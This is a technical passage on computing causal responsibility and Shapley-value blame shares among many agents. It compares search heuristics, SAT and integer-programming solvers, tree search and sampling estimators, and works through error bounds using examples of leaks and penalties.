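The degree of responsibility depends on the smallest contingency, but any valid contingency gives a lower bound. If an agent becomes decisive once four others hold back, its degree is at least 1/5. For a harm that depends directly on who acts, an evaluator checks a contingency by testing that, under it, the harm still happens if the agent acts and doesn't happen if the agent holds back. A search that makes both checks may understate the degree if it stops early, but can't overstate it. If the first check is skipped, the search can assign responsibility to an agent that made no difference.

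### Covering heuristics

In the ring of five, the simple covering method holds back both members of each uncovered pair and gives X a degree of 1/5 instead of 1/4. If the harm is $660,000, X's charge falls from $165,000 to $132,000.

The evaluator corrects this with a second pass, letting the held-back agents act again one at a time and reversing any step that brings back the leak. Suppose agents 1 to 4 are holding back. Agent 1 can't act again because it would complete a pair with agent 5, but agent 2 can because both its neighbours are holding back. That leaves three agents holding back, which is the right number.

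A greedy method holds back whichever agent takes part in the most remaining routes to the harm and repeats until no route is left. On the ring, it also holds back three agents. With $m$ routes, it holds back at most about $1 + \ln m$ times the smallest number of agents that would block every route.

Even with the second pass, the search can end with a contingency far larger than the smallest one. Suppose the leak happens if X acts, or if agent H and any one of ten helpers act. X becomes decisive once H holds back, so its degree is 1/2. Now suppose the evaluator starts with all eleven other agents holding back and lets H act again first. The leak doesn't return, because the helpers are still holding back, but letting any one of them act again would now cause it. The search stops at a contingency of ten and puts X's degree at 1/11, so X is charged $60,000 instead of $330,000.

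Covering can also hold back too many agents. To make ring agent 1 decisive, the method must hold back X and break the three pairs that don't include agent 1. If it holds back agents 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, agent 1 has no neighbour left to act with and can't cause the leak. The contingency is then invalid, and an evaluator who stopped there would give agent 1 a degree of 0. Letting agent 2 act again makes the contingency valid.

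These errors all lower the degree, so averaging several runs of the search doesn't remove them. The evaluator should take the highest degree verified in any run.

### SAT, MaxSAT and integer programming

Where the rule for the harm is known, general-purpose solvers can do the search. A SAT solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, wrote the test for a cause as such a formula, using Halpern's 2015 definition. The formula describes a world in which:

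- the harm does not happen
- the background conditions are as they were
- the suspected actions are reversed
- every other variable either follows its equation or keeps its actual value.

If the solver finds such a world, the suspected actions together pass the counterfactual test. But some of them may be unnecessary, and ruling that out required listing every solution of a similar formula.

Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *From Checking to Inference*, replaced the listing with an optimisation. Their formula lets the solver leave suspected actions as they were, and the solver minimises the number it reverses. In the MaxSAT version, hard clauses must be true, while soft clauses can be false at a penalty. Each suspected action gets a soft clause that is true if the action keeps its actual value and adds a penalty of 1 otherwise, so the solution with the lowest total penalty reverses the fewest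 actions. The integer programming version expresses the same problem as linear inequalities.

Ibrahim and Pretschner asked whether the two throws together caused the bottle to shatter. The lowest-cost solution had a cost of 1. In that solution, Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, his rock still misses as it actually did, and the bottle survives. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause by itself, and Billy's is superfluous.

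A second integer program doesn't need a list of suspects. It sorts variables into those that follow their equations, those held at their actual values and those reversed, and makes the first group as large as possible. This gives the cause with the highest degree of responsibility, which Ibrahim and Pretschner define as 1 divided by the total number of reversed and held variables. In the detailed model of the bottle, the program reverses "Suzy's rock hits" and holds "Billy's rock hits" at no, so the degree is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives 1, because it doesn't count holding a variable at its actual value as a change. Both measures give 1/4 on the ring, because X and three ring agents must all be reversed and no intermediate variables need holding.

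The program returns only one cause, so a penalty scheme would have to run it again for each agent, requiring that agent to be among those reversed. The scheme would also have to check that the harm returns when the agent acts. Without this check, a bystander could be included with X and three ring agents in a set of five whose reversal prevents the leak, and would receive a degree of 1/5 despite doing nothing to cause it.

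Ibrahim and Pretschner tested the methods on 224 questions about suspected causes in large models. The 2019 method answered 187 of them within the limits of two hours and the available memory. The MaxSAT and integer programs answered all of them, each within about 100 seconds. Finding a cause without being given suspects was slower. It took 63 seconds on a model with about 8,000 variables, but 1,400 seconds on a more intricate model with 6,600, in which thieves inside a company try to obtain a master encryption key. With 7,150 variables, the second model exhausted the machine's 16 gigabytes of memory. Exact answers are evidently possible for large models despite the hardness theorems, though these tests covered only two-valued variables and fully known equations.

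An integer programming solver that runs out of time still gives upper and lower bounds on an agent's degree of responsibility. On the ring, the linear relaxation shows that any contingency for X needs at least three agents. If the best contingency found so far has four, X's degree lies between 1/5 and 1/4. A covering heuristic alone gives only the lower bound.

### Formulas that need no search

Chockler and colleagues' linear-time method applies when each agent appears only once in the rule for the harm. Suppose a wrongful refund goes out if A requests it and either B or C approves it, or if D overrides the check:

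$$\text{harm} = (A \wedge (B \vee C)) \vee D.$$

All four acted. To find B's degree, start with B and work outwards:

1. B is decisive for "B or C" only if C holds back, which is one change.
2. A must act for B's approval to matter, and it already does, so the count stays at one.
3. D could still cause the harm alone, so D must hold back too. The count is now two and B's degree is 1/3.

C's degree is also 1/3. A becomes decisive if D holds back, and D becomes decisive if A holds back, so each has degree 1/2. While computing these degrees, the method records the smallest number of agents that must hold back to make each part of the formula false. It adds these numbers for parts joined by "or" and takes the smaller one for parts joined by "and".

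If an agent appears twice, treating its appearances as separate agents can distort its degree in either direction. On the ring, this lowers X's degree. It raises the degree of $p$ in an example from Chockler and colleagues, the formula "$p$ or not $p$". The formula is true whatever $p$ is, so $p$ is not a cause of it, but the first appearance of $p$ becomes a cause when the two are treated as separate variables.

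Team plans often have a simple structure too. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Natasha Alechina, Joseph Halpern and Brian Logan, 2020) shows how to write a plan as structural equations and proves that computing degrees of responsibility takes polynomial time for many plans. Suppose a plan needs every task done and three agents skip theirs. If any two of them had done their tasks, the plan's success would have depended on the third, so each has a degree of 1/3, which the evaluator can find by counting the skipped tasks.

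### Monte Carlo tree search

When agents act over many steps, an early action changes what the others see and do later, and there may be no short formula to give a solver. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) instead search through sets of replaced actions and simulate each altered run to see how it ends.

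The definition of a cause comes from Triantafyllou and colleagues' earlier work and takes account of what each agent knew. Suppose replacing a set of actions reverses the outcome. A replaced action belongs to the cause if its agent has the same information at that point in the altered run as in the real one. If the information differs, the action belongs to the contingency. The set must also be minimal, meaning that replacing only part of it would not reverse the outcome. An agent's score for the set is the number of its own actions in the cause divided by the total number of replaced actions, and its degree of responsibility is its highest score over all valid sets. If a valid set contains two actions by A and one by B, all in the cause, A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3. When each agent has only one action, the formula reduces to $1/(k+1)$.

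Each path down the search tree describes one set of replaced actions. From the root, the search chooses a time step, then an agent, then an action to replace the one the agent would have taken given the replacements so far. It then either stops and evaluates the set or adds another replacement at a later time step. Unlike an ordinary game tree, which branches at every move, this tree branches only over changes.

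The search prunes a branch when nothing below it could improve the answer. Once a set of replacements reverses the outcome, larger sets containing the same actions can't be minimal, and changing only the last replacement can't raise anyone's score. The search therefore removes the whole branch for that choice of time step and agent. It also removes sets that contain a successful set found elsewhere, sets it has already evaluated, and branches with nothing left to explore.

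**Scoring.** Each evaluated set receives one score per agent, equal to the agent's degree for that set, plus a hint specific to the game, such as how close the losing team came to winning. The hint helps when most sets fail to reverse the outcome and so score zero for everyone. On each pass the search puts half the weight on the hint and half on one agent's score, taking the agents in turn. At each point it follows the branch $v$ with the highest value of

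$$\frac{Q(v)}{N(v)} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(v)}},$$

where $Q(v)$ is the total weighted score of earlier passes through $v$, $N(v)$ is their number and $N$ is the number of passes through the point above. The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried.

**Backpropagation.** After each evaluation, the search adds the scores to every point on the path back to the root. If a set that looked minimal turns out to contain a smaller successful one, the search deletes its branch and subtracts the branch's scores and visits from the points above. Otherwise, the old scores would keep steering later passes toward that part of the tree.

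Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the method on three card games between two teams of two: Euchre, Spades and a team version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. They divided blame between the two players on the losing team and treated the opponents as part of the environment. For each card game and hand size, they ran every search method ten times on each of 50 lost games. They limited a cause and its contingency to four actions in total.

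| Ten cards per player | Steps to reach exact degrees in every run | Steps to exhaust all possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Euchre | at most 420,000 | up to more than 10 billion |
| Spades | at most 350,000 | up to more than 6.2 billion |

In over 90% of runs, the search reached the right answer within 200,000 steps for Euchre and 50,000 for Spades. The researchers could recognise the right answer because they had computed it separately, but an investigator with a real case would not know when the search had found it. The billions of steps in the other column are needed to prove that no better set exists. A fairer comparison is with a brute-force pass through the same tree, also measured to the point where it reaches the right answer. The new method took at least 30% fewer steps than that pass in several settings, including ten-card Spades, and almost 80% fewer in one.

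The researchers could not compute the exact degrees for larger hands. Instead, they forced the losing players to make unusual choices at five random points each, then searched only those actions to get lower limits on the degrees. In thirteen-card Goofspiel, the search reached these limits in 96% of runs. Reaching a lower limit doesn't show that the degree is right, because the other actions may contain a better set.

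The limit of four actions creates a similar problem. When all eleven agents act and six are enough to cause the harm, preventing it requires removing at least six actions. A search limited to four would give every agent a degree of 0, and more computing time would not change this.

### Sets that only look minimal

Triantafyllou and Radanovic point out that confirming a set is minimal requires checking all its subsets. For four replaced actions with nine alternatives each, the smaller subsets contain 3,438 combinations.

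Until the search has made those checks, it can overstate degrees. Suppose replacing one of A's actions would have won the game, but the search has so far tried replacing it only together with one of B's. It then gives each agent 1/2, when A should get 1 and B 0. The search can also give too much to an agent that did contribute. If replacing one action of each agent is enough to win, each should get 1/2, but a set that includes a second, unnecessary action of A's gives A 2/3 and B 1/3. Pruning corrects these errors only when the search finds the smaller set.

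An evaluator can remove many false charges by restoring each action in a successful set on its own. If the outcome stays reversed, that action was superfluous. This takes at most four evaluations for a set of four. The test would clear B in the first example, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining set is minimal, because restoring two actions together may leave the outcome reversed even when restoring either one alone does not.

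### When the randomness is unknown

The results above assume that the investigator knows every random influence on the game, including how the opponents would have responded to different cards. When these influences are unknown, Triantafyllou and Radanovic infer which values are consistent with the observed game, draw ten samples, run the search on each and average the degrees. With up to 500,000 steps in total, the larger of the two agents' errors was at most 0.25 in over 75% of runs. In nine-card Goofspiel, it was at most 0.15 in 86% of runs.

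An error of 0.25 on a harm of $660,000 is $165,000. Extra computation doesn't remove this error, since errors remained even when the search had enough steps to find the exact degrees in most of the samples. The observed game doesn't contain enough information about what would have happened if the agents had acted differently.

Both this error and the error from sets that only look minimal can raise or lower a degree. Because degrees lie between 0 and 1, any error must lower a true degree of 1 or raise a true degree of 0. Averaging over uncertain histories therefore tends to narrow the gap between the degrees of the most and least responsible agents.

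### Approximate search since 2023

In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) look for all the causes of an outcome under Halpern's 2015 definition. Their basic method is a beam search. It tries every change to a single variable, keeps the few that seem closest to preventing the outcome, adds one more change to each and repeats. It handles variables with more than two values and doesn't need the causal model's equations, only a way to test a change and a rule for judging how close a failed change came to preventing the outcome. The rule has to be designed for each kind of problem.

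On 300 small random models, a search that kept four candidates at each step found exactly the right causes in 59% of cases. Keeping 256 raised this to 83% but took about nine times as many model calls. Missing a cause can also produce false ones. If A alone is a cause and the search misses it, the search may report A with B, A with C and so on. B and C then appear among the causes although neither mattered.

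A second method works backwards from the harm through a map of which variables influence which others. On the master-key model with ten attackers, it found every cause in about 1.2 seconds. When Reyd and colleagues added false links to the map, the exact version of the method still found every cause but needed more calls. When they removed up to one true link per variable, the share of models it solved fell from 100% to 40%, and removing up to two lowered it to 14%. An investigator who is unsure whether two agents could communicate should therefore include the link.

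For systems with random behaviour, Reyd and colleagues repeat doubtful tests more often than clear ones, which cuts model calls by up to 37% with little loss of accuracy. This would help with language-model agents, where every test needs several reruns. The method still outputs a list of causes, so a penalty scheme would have to calculate the degrees of responsibility from that list.

Researchers also use approximate responsibility to explain image classifiers. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) applies a tool called ReX, which treats each pixel as a possible cause of the classifier's label. Ranking pixels by exact responsibility is NP-complete, so ReX masks parts of the image, checks whether the label stays the same, and gives more responsibility to the pixels that appear most often in combinations that keep the label. It then adds pixels in order of rank until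 they are enough to produce the label. Ranking a pixel wrongly can make the explanation larger than necessary. In a penalty scheme, the same error would mean charging an agent wrongly.

The measure is also different. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024), by Chockler, Kelly, Kroening and Sun, defines a pixel's "sufficient responsibility" as 1 divided by the size of a minimal set of pixels that contains it and is enough to produce the label when all other pixels are masked. On the ring, X can cause the leak alone and would get 1, while each ring agent needs one neighbour and would get 1/2. All six agents have a degree of responsibility of 1/4. An authority that borrowed this method would charge agents for how easily they could have caused the harm, rather than for how close each came to being decisive when all six acted.

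### Searches on language-model agents

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes Triantafyllou and colleagues' work as part of the theoretical basis for finding the causes of failures among language-model agents. The tools for real runs use simpler searches. *CausalFlow* (2026) takes a failed run, asks a language model for several small corrections to one step, and reruns everything after that step. The step scores 1 if at least one correction leads to success and 0 otherwise. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes C3, a method for teams of agents. C3 keeps the history before a decision fixed and tries different messages or actions for one agent.

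Changing one step at a time misses any cause that needs a contingency (a change to other steps as well). If all eleven agents act and six are enough to cause the harm, every step scores 0. A step whose correction alone could have prevented the harm also scores 0 if the language model never generates the right correction.

The rule that one success is enough can also lead the tool to blame harmless steps, because a rerun sometimes succeeds by luck. If a run has a 10% chance of succeeding whatever happens at a given step, five independent attempts produce at least one success 41% of the time. Trying more corrections makes the tool more likely to find a real cause, but ten attempts raise the chance of blaming a harmless step to 65%. Canale and Soulis's placebo reruns, which repeat the original action, would show how much of the apparent effect is luck.

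## Estimating Shapley values by sampling

An agent's Shapley value is an average over all orders of the agents, so an evaluator learns little about it by finding a single contingency. The evaluator can still estimate it from a random sample of orders.

### The permutation algorithm

Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used random sampling for voting games, and Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada extended it to games in general in 2009. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, give the algorithm in a form that uses each order for all the agents:

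1. Draw an order of the agents at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Add the agents one at a time, in that order, to the group that behaves properly, and evaluate the harm avoided after each addition.
3. Record each agent's marginal contribution.
4. Repeat for $m$ orders and average each agent's contributions.

Suppose the evaluator draws the order 3, X, 1, 4, 2, 5 for the ring of five and the outsider X. After agents 3, X and 1 have joined, agents 4 and 5 can still leak the database together. Agent 4 joins next and the leak stops, so agent 4 gets a 1 for this order and the others get 0.

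The estimate is unbiased because an agent's Shapley value is defined as its average contribution over all orders. If every order is equally likely, that average equals the expected contribution in one random order, and averaging over $m$ random orders doesn't change the expectation. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) gives this proof.

The shares also add up to the whole harm, whichever orders the evaluator happens to draw. If $S_k$ is the group formed by the first $k$ agents in an order, the contributions are

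$$[v(S_1)-0]+[v(S_2)-v(S_1)]+\dots+[v(N)-v(S_{n-1})]=v(N),$$

because every term except the last cancels. Each order divides exactly the harm that would have been avoided if everyone had behaved properly, and so does the average. One agent's underblame is therefore always another's overblame. If X is pivotal in five of ten sampled orders, its estimated share is 1/2 instead of 5/12. X then pays $55,000 too much on a harm of $660,000, and the ring agents together pay $55,000 too little.

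### How many orders are needed

Maleki and colleagues give two formulas for the number of orders that keeps an agent's error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range $r$ of the agent's marginal contributions, which is the gap between the largest and the smallest. Chebyshev's inequality needs their variance $\sigma^2$:

$$m \ge \frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2} \quad\text{(Hoeffding)}, \qquad m \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta\epsilon^2} \quad\text{(Chebyshev)}.$$

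X's contribution is always 0 or 1, so its range is 1 and its variance is 5/12 × 7/12, or about 0.24. To get within 10% of X's share with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 1,063 orders by Hoeffding's formula and 2,800 by Chebyshev's. Neither number depends directly on the number of agents. But with more agents the typical share is smaller, so the same relative accuracy requires a smaller $\epsilon$ and therefore more orders.

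### A thousand agents

Suppose 1,000 agents act and any 500 of them would have been enough to cause the harm. The agents are interchangeable, so each has a share of 0.001 and owes $660 of the $660,000. The evaluator doesn't know they are interchangeable, so it has to estimate their shares by sampling.

Going through an order one agent at a time could take 1,000 evaluations. If adding agents to a group that avoids the harm never brings the harm back, each order has exactly one pivotal agent, and the evaluator can find it by binary search. If the harm still happens when the first 500 agents behave properly, the pivotal agent comes later and the next test covers the first 750. If not, the next test covers the first 250. Ten evaluations are enough, because ten halvings reduce 1,000 positions to one.

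The assumption can fail, for example when A's good behaviour prevents the harm, B's then provokes another agent into causing it after all, and C's prevents it again. The contributions in that order are 1, −1 and 1. Binary search finds only A or only C, so its shares still add up to the harm but are biased.

If the assumption holds, an agent is pivotal in each random order with probability 0.001. The number of orders in which it is pivotal follows a binomial distribution, which is close to a normal curve when the expected count is in the hundreds. For an error of at most 10% of the share, or 0.0001, with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

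$$m = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999}{0.0001^2} \approx 384{,}000.$$

| Method of calculation | Orders | Evaluations at ten per order |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 384,000 | 3.8 million |
| Chebyshev | 2 million | 20 million |
| Hoeffding | 184 million | 1.8 billion |

Hoeffding's formula requires 480 times as many orders as the normal approximation. It uses only the range of the contributions, so the sample must be large enough for an agent that is pivotal half the time, whose contributions vary far more than those of an agent that is pivotal once in a thousand orders. Maleki and colleagues warn against the normal approximation because its error is unknown when the distribution of contributions is unknown. This matters little here, because each contribution is either yes or no and the form of the distribution is therefore known.

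At one minute each, 3.8 million evaluations take about seven years on one machine and under three days on a thousand machines. But with 95% confidence for each agent, about 50 of the 1,000 estimates would be off by more than 10%. To be 95% confident that all the estimates are within 10%, the evaluator can divide the 5% risk of error equally among the agents, as *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) does in its own bound. Each estimate may then have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of being off by more than 10%, which requires sampling about 1.6 million orders.

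If an evaluator stopped after 1,000 orders, the charges would be largely random. Each agent would have a $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, chance of never being pivotal. On average, 368 agents would pay nothing, 368 would pay the correct $660, 184 would pay double and 80 would pay at least triple. The charges would still total exactly $660,000, and each agent's expected charge would be correct. Whether they would still deter agents depends on how agents respond to random error.

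### More even samples

Some of this scatter comes from the agent's position in the order. In the ring example, X's position alone determines whether it is pivotal, except in fourth place, where it also matters which agents came earlier. Stratified sampling removes this source of variance by fixing how many samples come from each position. With equal numbers from all six positions, the variance of X's estimated share falls by a factor of almost six. If the evaluator takes nearly all the samples from the fourth position, the variance falls by a factor of about 35. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that stratified sampling with the best allocation never has a higher variance than sampling random orders. But the best allocation depends on the variance within each position, which the evaluator has to estimate first.

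Sampling positions separately for each agent keeps the estimates unbiased, but the shares may not add up to the harm because they no longer come from the same orders. Rotation avoids this problem. The evaluator draws one random order of the 1,000 agents, then repeatedly moves the first agent to the end until every agent has occupied every position once. Each rotation is itself a random order, so the shares stay unbiased, and they add up to the harm because they all come from the same orders. In the example, every agent is pivotal in exactly one rotation, and 10,000 evaluations give the exact shares. The shares are exact only because position alone decides who is pivotal. Rotation removes less of the error when the result also depends on which agents came earlier.

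Paired sampling evaluates each order together with its reverse, so an agent that comes early in one comes late in the other. For X, using a pair instead of two independent orders divides the variance of the estimate by 3.5. Pairing barely improves the estimates for the 1,000 agents, because an agent that is pivotal in one order in a thousand is usually pivotal in neither order of a pair.

*Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) describes a truncated version that saves computation by setting all later contributions in an order to zero once the group's value is within some tolerance of the total. This adds no error if the harm is all-or-nothing and more good behaviour never brings it back once it is prevented, because every agent after the pivotal one contributes zero anyway. If the harm comes in degrees, truncation biases the estimates and leaves part of the harm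 unassigned.

### Using each evaluation for every agent

An evaluation in an ordinary random order helps to estimate the contributions of at most two agents, the one that has just joined and the next to join. Other estimators use the result for everyone. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, describe this approach as maximum sample reuse. In a simple version, the evaluator picks a group size $s$ between 1 and $n-1$, with every size equally likely, and then a random group $S$ of that size. The estimate of agent $i$'s share is $v(N)/n$ plus the average, over the sampled groups, of

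$$(n-1)\,v(S)\times\begin{cases}1/s & \text{if } i \text{ is in } S\\ -1/(n-s) & \text{if } i \text{ is not in } S.\end{cases}$$

The additions and subtractions for each group cancel across the agents. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) uses the same cancellation, with a different way of drawing groups, to get unbiased estimates that always sum to the total.

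However, individual estimates can be far off. Suppose the evaluator of the ring tests only the group X, 1, 3 and 4, which prevents the leak. The formula gives each of those four agents a share of 142% and each of the other two −233%. These errors average out slowly because, as Witter and colleagues explain, the variance depends on the size of $v(S)$, whereas with random orders it depends on the differences between neighbouring groups, which are usually much smaller. For the 1,000 agents, this estimator needs about 2.9 billion evaluations to match the accuracy that binary search reaches with 3.8 million.

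*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) combines sample reuse with stratification by group size. If the variance within each group size stays below a constant, the paper's bound on the mean squared error grows logarithmically with the number of agents, whereas earlier bounds grew linearly.

**Weighted regression.** KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, treats the shares as the unknowns in a regression. It predicts the harm a group avoids by adding up its members' shares. The exact Shapley values are the shares that sum to $v(N)$ and minimise

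$$\sum_{S}\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

over all groups except the empty one and the full one. The fit need not be close. For the ring, the exact shares predict 0.77 for X, 1, 3 and 4, whose true value is 1, and 0.35 for 1, 3 and 4, whose true value is 0. KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of groups and solves the same problem for those. The shares add up because the regression requires it, but with a finite sample they are slightly biased.

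If the harm is the sum of separate losses, one per agent, the regression is exact once the sampled groups are varied enough to determine every share. For the 1,000 agents, where the harm depends on a threshold, the regression needs about 150 million evaluations when all group sizes are equally likely. That is far fewer than plain reuse needs, but about 40 times as many as binary search needs.

**Leverage-score sampling.** KernelSHAP draws groups in proportion to their weight in the regression, so it draws very small and very large groups most often. With 1,000 agents, 13% of its samples would be groups of 1 or 999, which provide no information about a threshold near 500. Musco and Witter (*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2024) instead draw groups according to their leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each observation matters to a regression.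 They prove that a group of $s$ of the $n$ agents has leverage $1/\binom{n}{s}$, so every size should be drawn equally often.

Leverage SHAP estimates shares that, when added up, predict the harm caused by groups of agents almost as well as the exact shares do. The number of evaluations it needs grows roughly as $n\log n$. The resulting bound on the error in the shares is looser when adding up shares predicts the harm poorly. The bound also assumes that the shares are not all equal, so it does not cover 1,000 equally blameworthy agents.

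In Musco and Witter's experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in common use. Pairing each group with its complement, all the other agents, cut the error by a factor of roughly four or more. Pairing would not help with the 1,000 agents, because when a group prevents the harm its complement doesn't, so the complement's result can be predicted from the group's.

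**Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo**, by Witter and colleagues, combines regression with the reuse formula. It fits a simple function $f$ to some of the evaluations, computes the exact Shapley values of $f$, and applies the reuse formula to the differences between $v$ and $f$. The variance then depends only on how badly $f$ fits. The function can be linear or a set of decision trees, because the Shapley values of both are quick to compute.

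Fitting $f$ to the same evaluations used for the correction would bias the correction, because $f$ will tend to fit those evaluations too well. Witter and colleagues prevent this by cross-fitting. They split the evaluations into ten parts, fit $f$ to nine, use the tenth for the correction, and rotate through all ten. For the 1,000 agents, a function that predicted the harm from group size alone could fit perfectly and leave nothing to correct. Decision trees that split on one agent at a time would probably fit a threshold in group size poorly.

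### Errors at equal budgets

Witter and colleagues compared the main methods on eight datasets. The players were the input features of a prediction model, and each method used 40 evaluations per feature. They measured error by adding up the squared errors of all the shares and dividing by the sum of the squared true shares.

| Method | Mean relative squared error | Square root | Unbiased | Shares add up |
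|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders (Permutation SHAP) | 0.00148 | 3.8% | yes | yes |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% | no | yes |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% | no | yes |
| Regression-adjusted, linear | 0.00054 | 2.3% | yes | yes |
| Regression-adjusted, trees | 0.00014 | 1.2% | yes | on average |

The linear version adds cross-fitting to the regression used in Leverage SHAP, so the average difference between their errors, about 17%, is the increase in error from making the estimates unbiased. The trees' advantage varied widely. On one dataset their error was about 245 times lower than that of random orders, while on another it was only 10% below Leverage SHAP's. With very few evaluations, the trees did worse than KernelSHAP.

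This ranking may not carry over to blame for all-or-nothing harms. Random orders come last in the table, but in the 1,000-agent example they need far fewer evaluations than regression because they can use binary search, which doesn't work for a model's graded predictions. The test problems were also ones where exact Shapley values could be computed, either because there were fewer than 30 features or because the model was made of decision trees. For larger problems, *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) checks estimators against a formula that approximates the Shapley value when there are many players, though so far only on synthetic data, where every quantity in the formula is known.

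If the estimated shares don't add up to the total blame, an evaluator can adjust them in two ways. Adding the same amount to every share keeps the estimates unbiased, but it can assign blame to a bystander whose share was correctly estimated as zero. Multiplying every share by the same factor leaves such bystanders at zero but introduces bias, because the factor depends on the same random errors as the shares.

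Reuse and regression can produce negative shares even when no agent reduced the harm. If the scheme raises these shares to zero, an agent with no true responsibility pays a positive amount on average. With a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.001, that amount is about 0.0004 of the harm, or $264. Sampling random orders never gives negative shares when the evaluations are exact and adding agents never brings back a harm that had been avoided.

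### Noise in single evaluations

With language-model agents, $v(S)$ is a probability, and one rerun shows only whether the harm was avoided that time, so binary search is no longer reliable. Suppose that, as four agents join in order, the probability of avoiding the harm rises from 0 to 0.5 with the first agent, stays there for the second and third, and rises to 1 with the fourth. The first and fourth agents should each get half the blame. Binary search with one rerun per test picks each of the four agents a quarter of the time, so the two agents that contributed nothing get half the blame between them, and drawing more orders doesn't correct this.

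In a simulator, the evaluator can fix the random influences for each order, which gives every group a definite outcome and makes the search valid again. Hosted language models don't allow this, so the evaluator has to repeat each test many times or use another method.

Going through every order one agent at a time remains unbiased with single reruns, but the noise can be much larger than small shares. If the probability of harm stays near one half for most groups, the difference between two reruns has a variance of about 0.5, compared with 0.001 for an exact evaluation in the 1,000-agent example. Reaching 10% accuracy would take about 192 million orders of up to 1,000 reruns each. Reuse needs far fewer reruns because each one helps average out the noise in every agent's share. If the evaluator first subtracts the predictable one half from each result, the reuse formula needs about 1.4 billion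 reruns, less than a hundredth as many.

The Shapley value is itself sensitive to noise in a few evaluations. For the eleven agents whose harm needed six, if one evaluation wrongly shows that agent 1 could have prevented the harm alone, agent 1's share doubles from 1/11 to 2/11. This happens because the Shapley value gives groups of each size the same total weight, and there are only eleven groups of one.

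Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, studied this problem for the value of training examples, where the noise comes from randomness in training. They computed the values of 20 images in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.038 for the Shapley value, so the rankings were almost unrelated, and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

The Banzhaf value is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over all groups of the other agents, with every group weighted equally. The same false reading for agent 1 would change its Banzhaf value by 1/1,024. Wang and Jia define a measure's safety margin as the smallest total error in the evaluations that could reverse the ranking of two agents whose average contributions differ by at least $\tau$ at every group size. For 30 agents, the margin is about $20\tau$ for the Shapley value and $16{,}384\tau$ for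 the Banzhaf value. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin in a broad family of measures. It is also easy to estimate, because the evaluator can draw random groups and subtract the average result of the groups without the agent from the average result of the groups with it.

These guarantees concern rankings under the worst possible errors, and results can differ under ordinary noise. When Wang and Jia used noisy values to find mislabelled examples, the Banzhaf value was the best of seven measures on 6 of 13 datasets.

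The more serious objection to using Banzhaf values to divide a fixed harm is that they don't add up to it. In the 1,000-agent example, each agent has a Banzhaf value of about 0.025, so the charges would total about 25 times the harm. If 300 agents had been enough to cause the harm, 701 would have to behave properly to prevent it. Random groups almost never contain that many agents, so the values and the charges would be practically zero.

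### How far fairness survives approximation

The exact Shapley value gives equal shares to agents with equal effects, but sampled estimates generally don't. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* points out that no number of samples can validly rank two players whose true values are equal. An evaluator who ranked the 1,000 agents by their estimated shares would be ordering them by sampling error, however many samples they took.

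Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, replace exact fairness with three conditions that must all hold with probability at least $1-\delta$:

- An agent that never makes a difference gets a share close to zero.
- Agents with equal effects get nearly equal shares.
- An agent that contributes at least as much as another to every group, and more to some, doesn't get a much smaller share.

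The tolerance for each agent is a fraction $\epsilon_1$ of its true share plus a fixed amount $\epsilon_2$. If $\epsilon_1$ is 10% and $\epsilon_2$ is zero, the charges for two agents that each owe $660 could differ by up to $132.

To find out how likely the conditions are to hold, Zhou and colleagues give each estimate a fidelity score:

$$f_i = \frac{(|\phi_i|+\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1)^2}{\text{variance of the estimate}}.$$

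When all the estimates come from the same orders, the probability of failure is at most $n/(\epsilon_1^2 f)$, where $f$ is the lowest score of any agent. For the 1,000 agents, this bound requires about 2 billion orders to guarantee a failure risk of at most 5%, although the binomial calculation shows that 1.6 million are enough to keep every agent's estimate within 10% of its share. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight.

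Because the guarantee depends on the lowest score, the algorithm always takes the next sample for the agent with the lowest score. It also samples more often from the positions where that agent's contributions have tended to be largest. In a test on ten agents that had each supplied data to train a shared model, the average error was about 1.2% of an agent's share, compared with 3.5% when sampling random orders. The new method ranked 3% to 5% of pairs of agents wrongly, compared with about 15% for random orders. Ten agents form only 1,024 groups, few enough to evaluate them all, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform with hundreds of agents.

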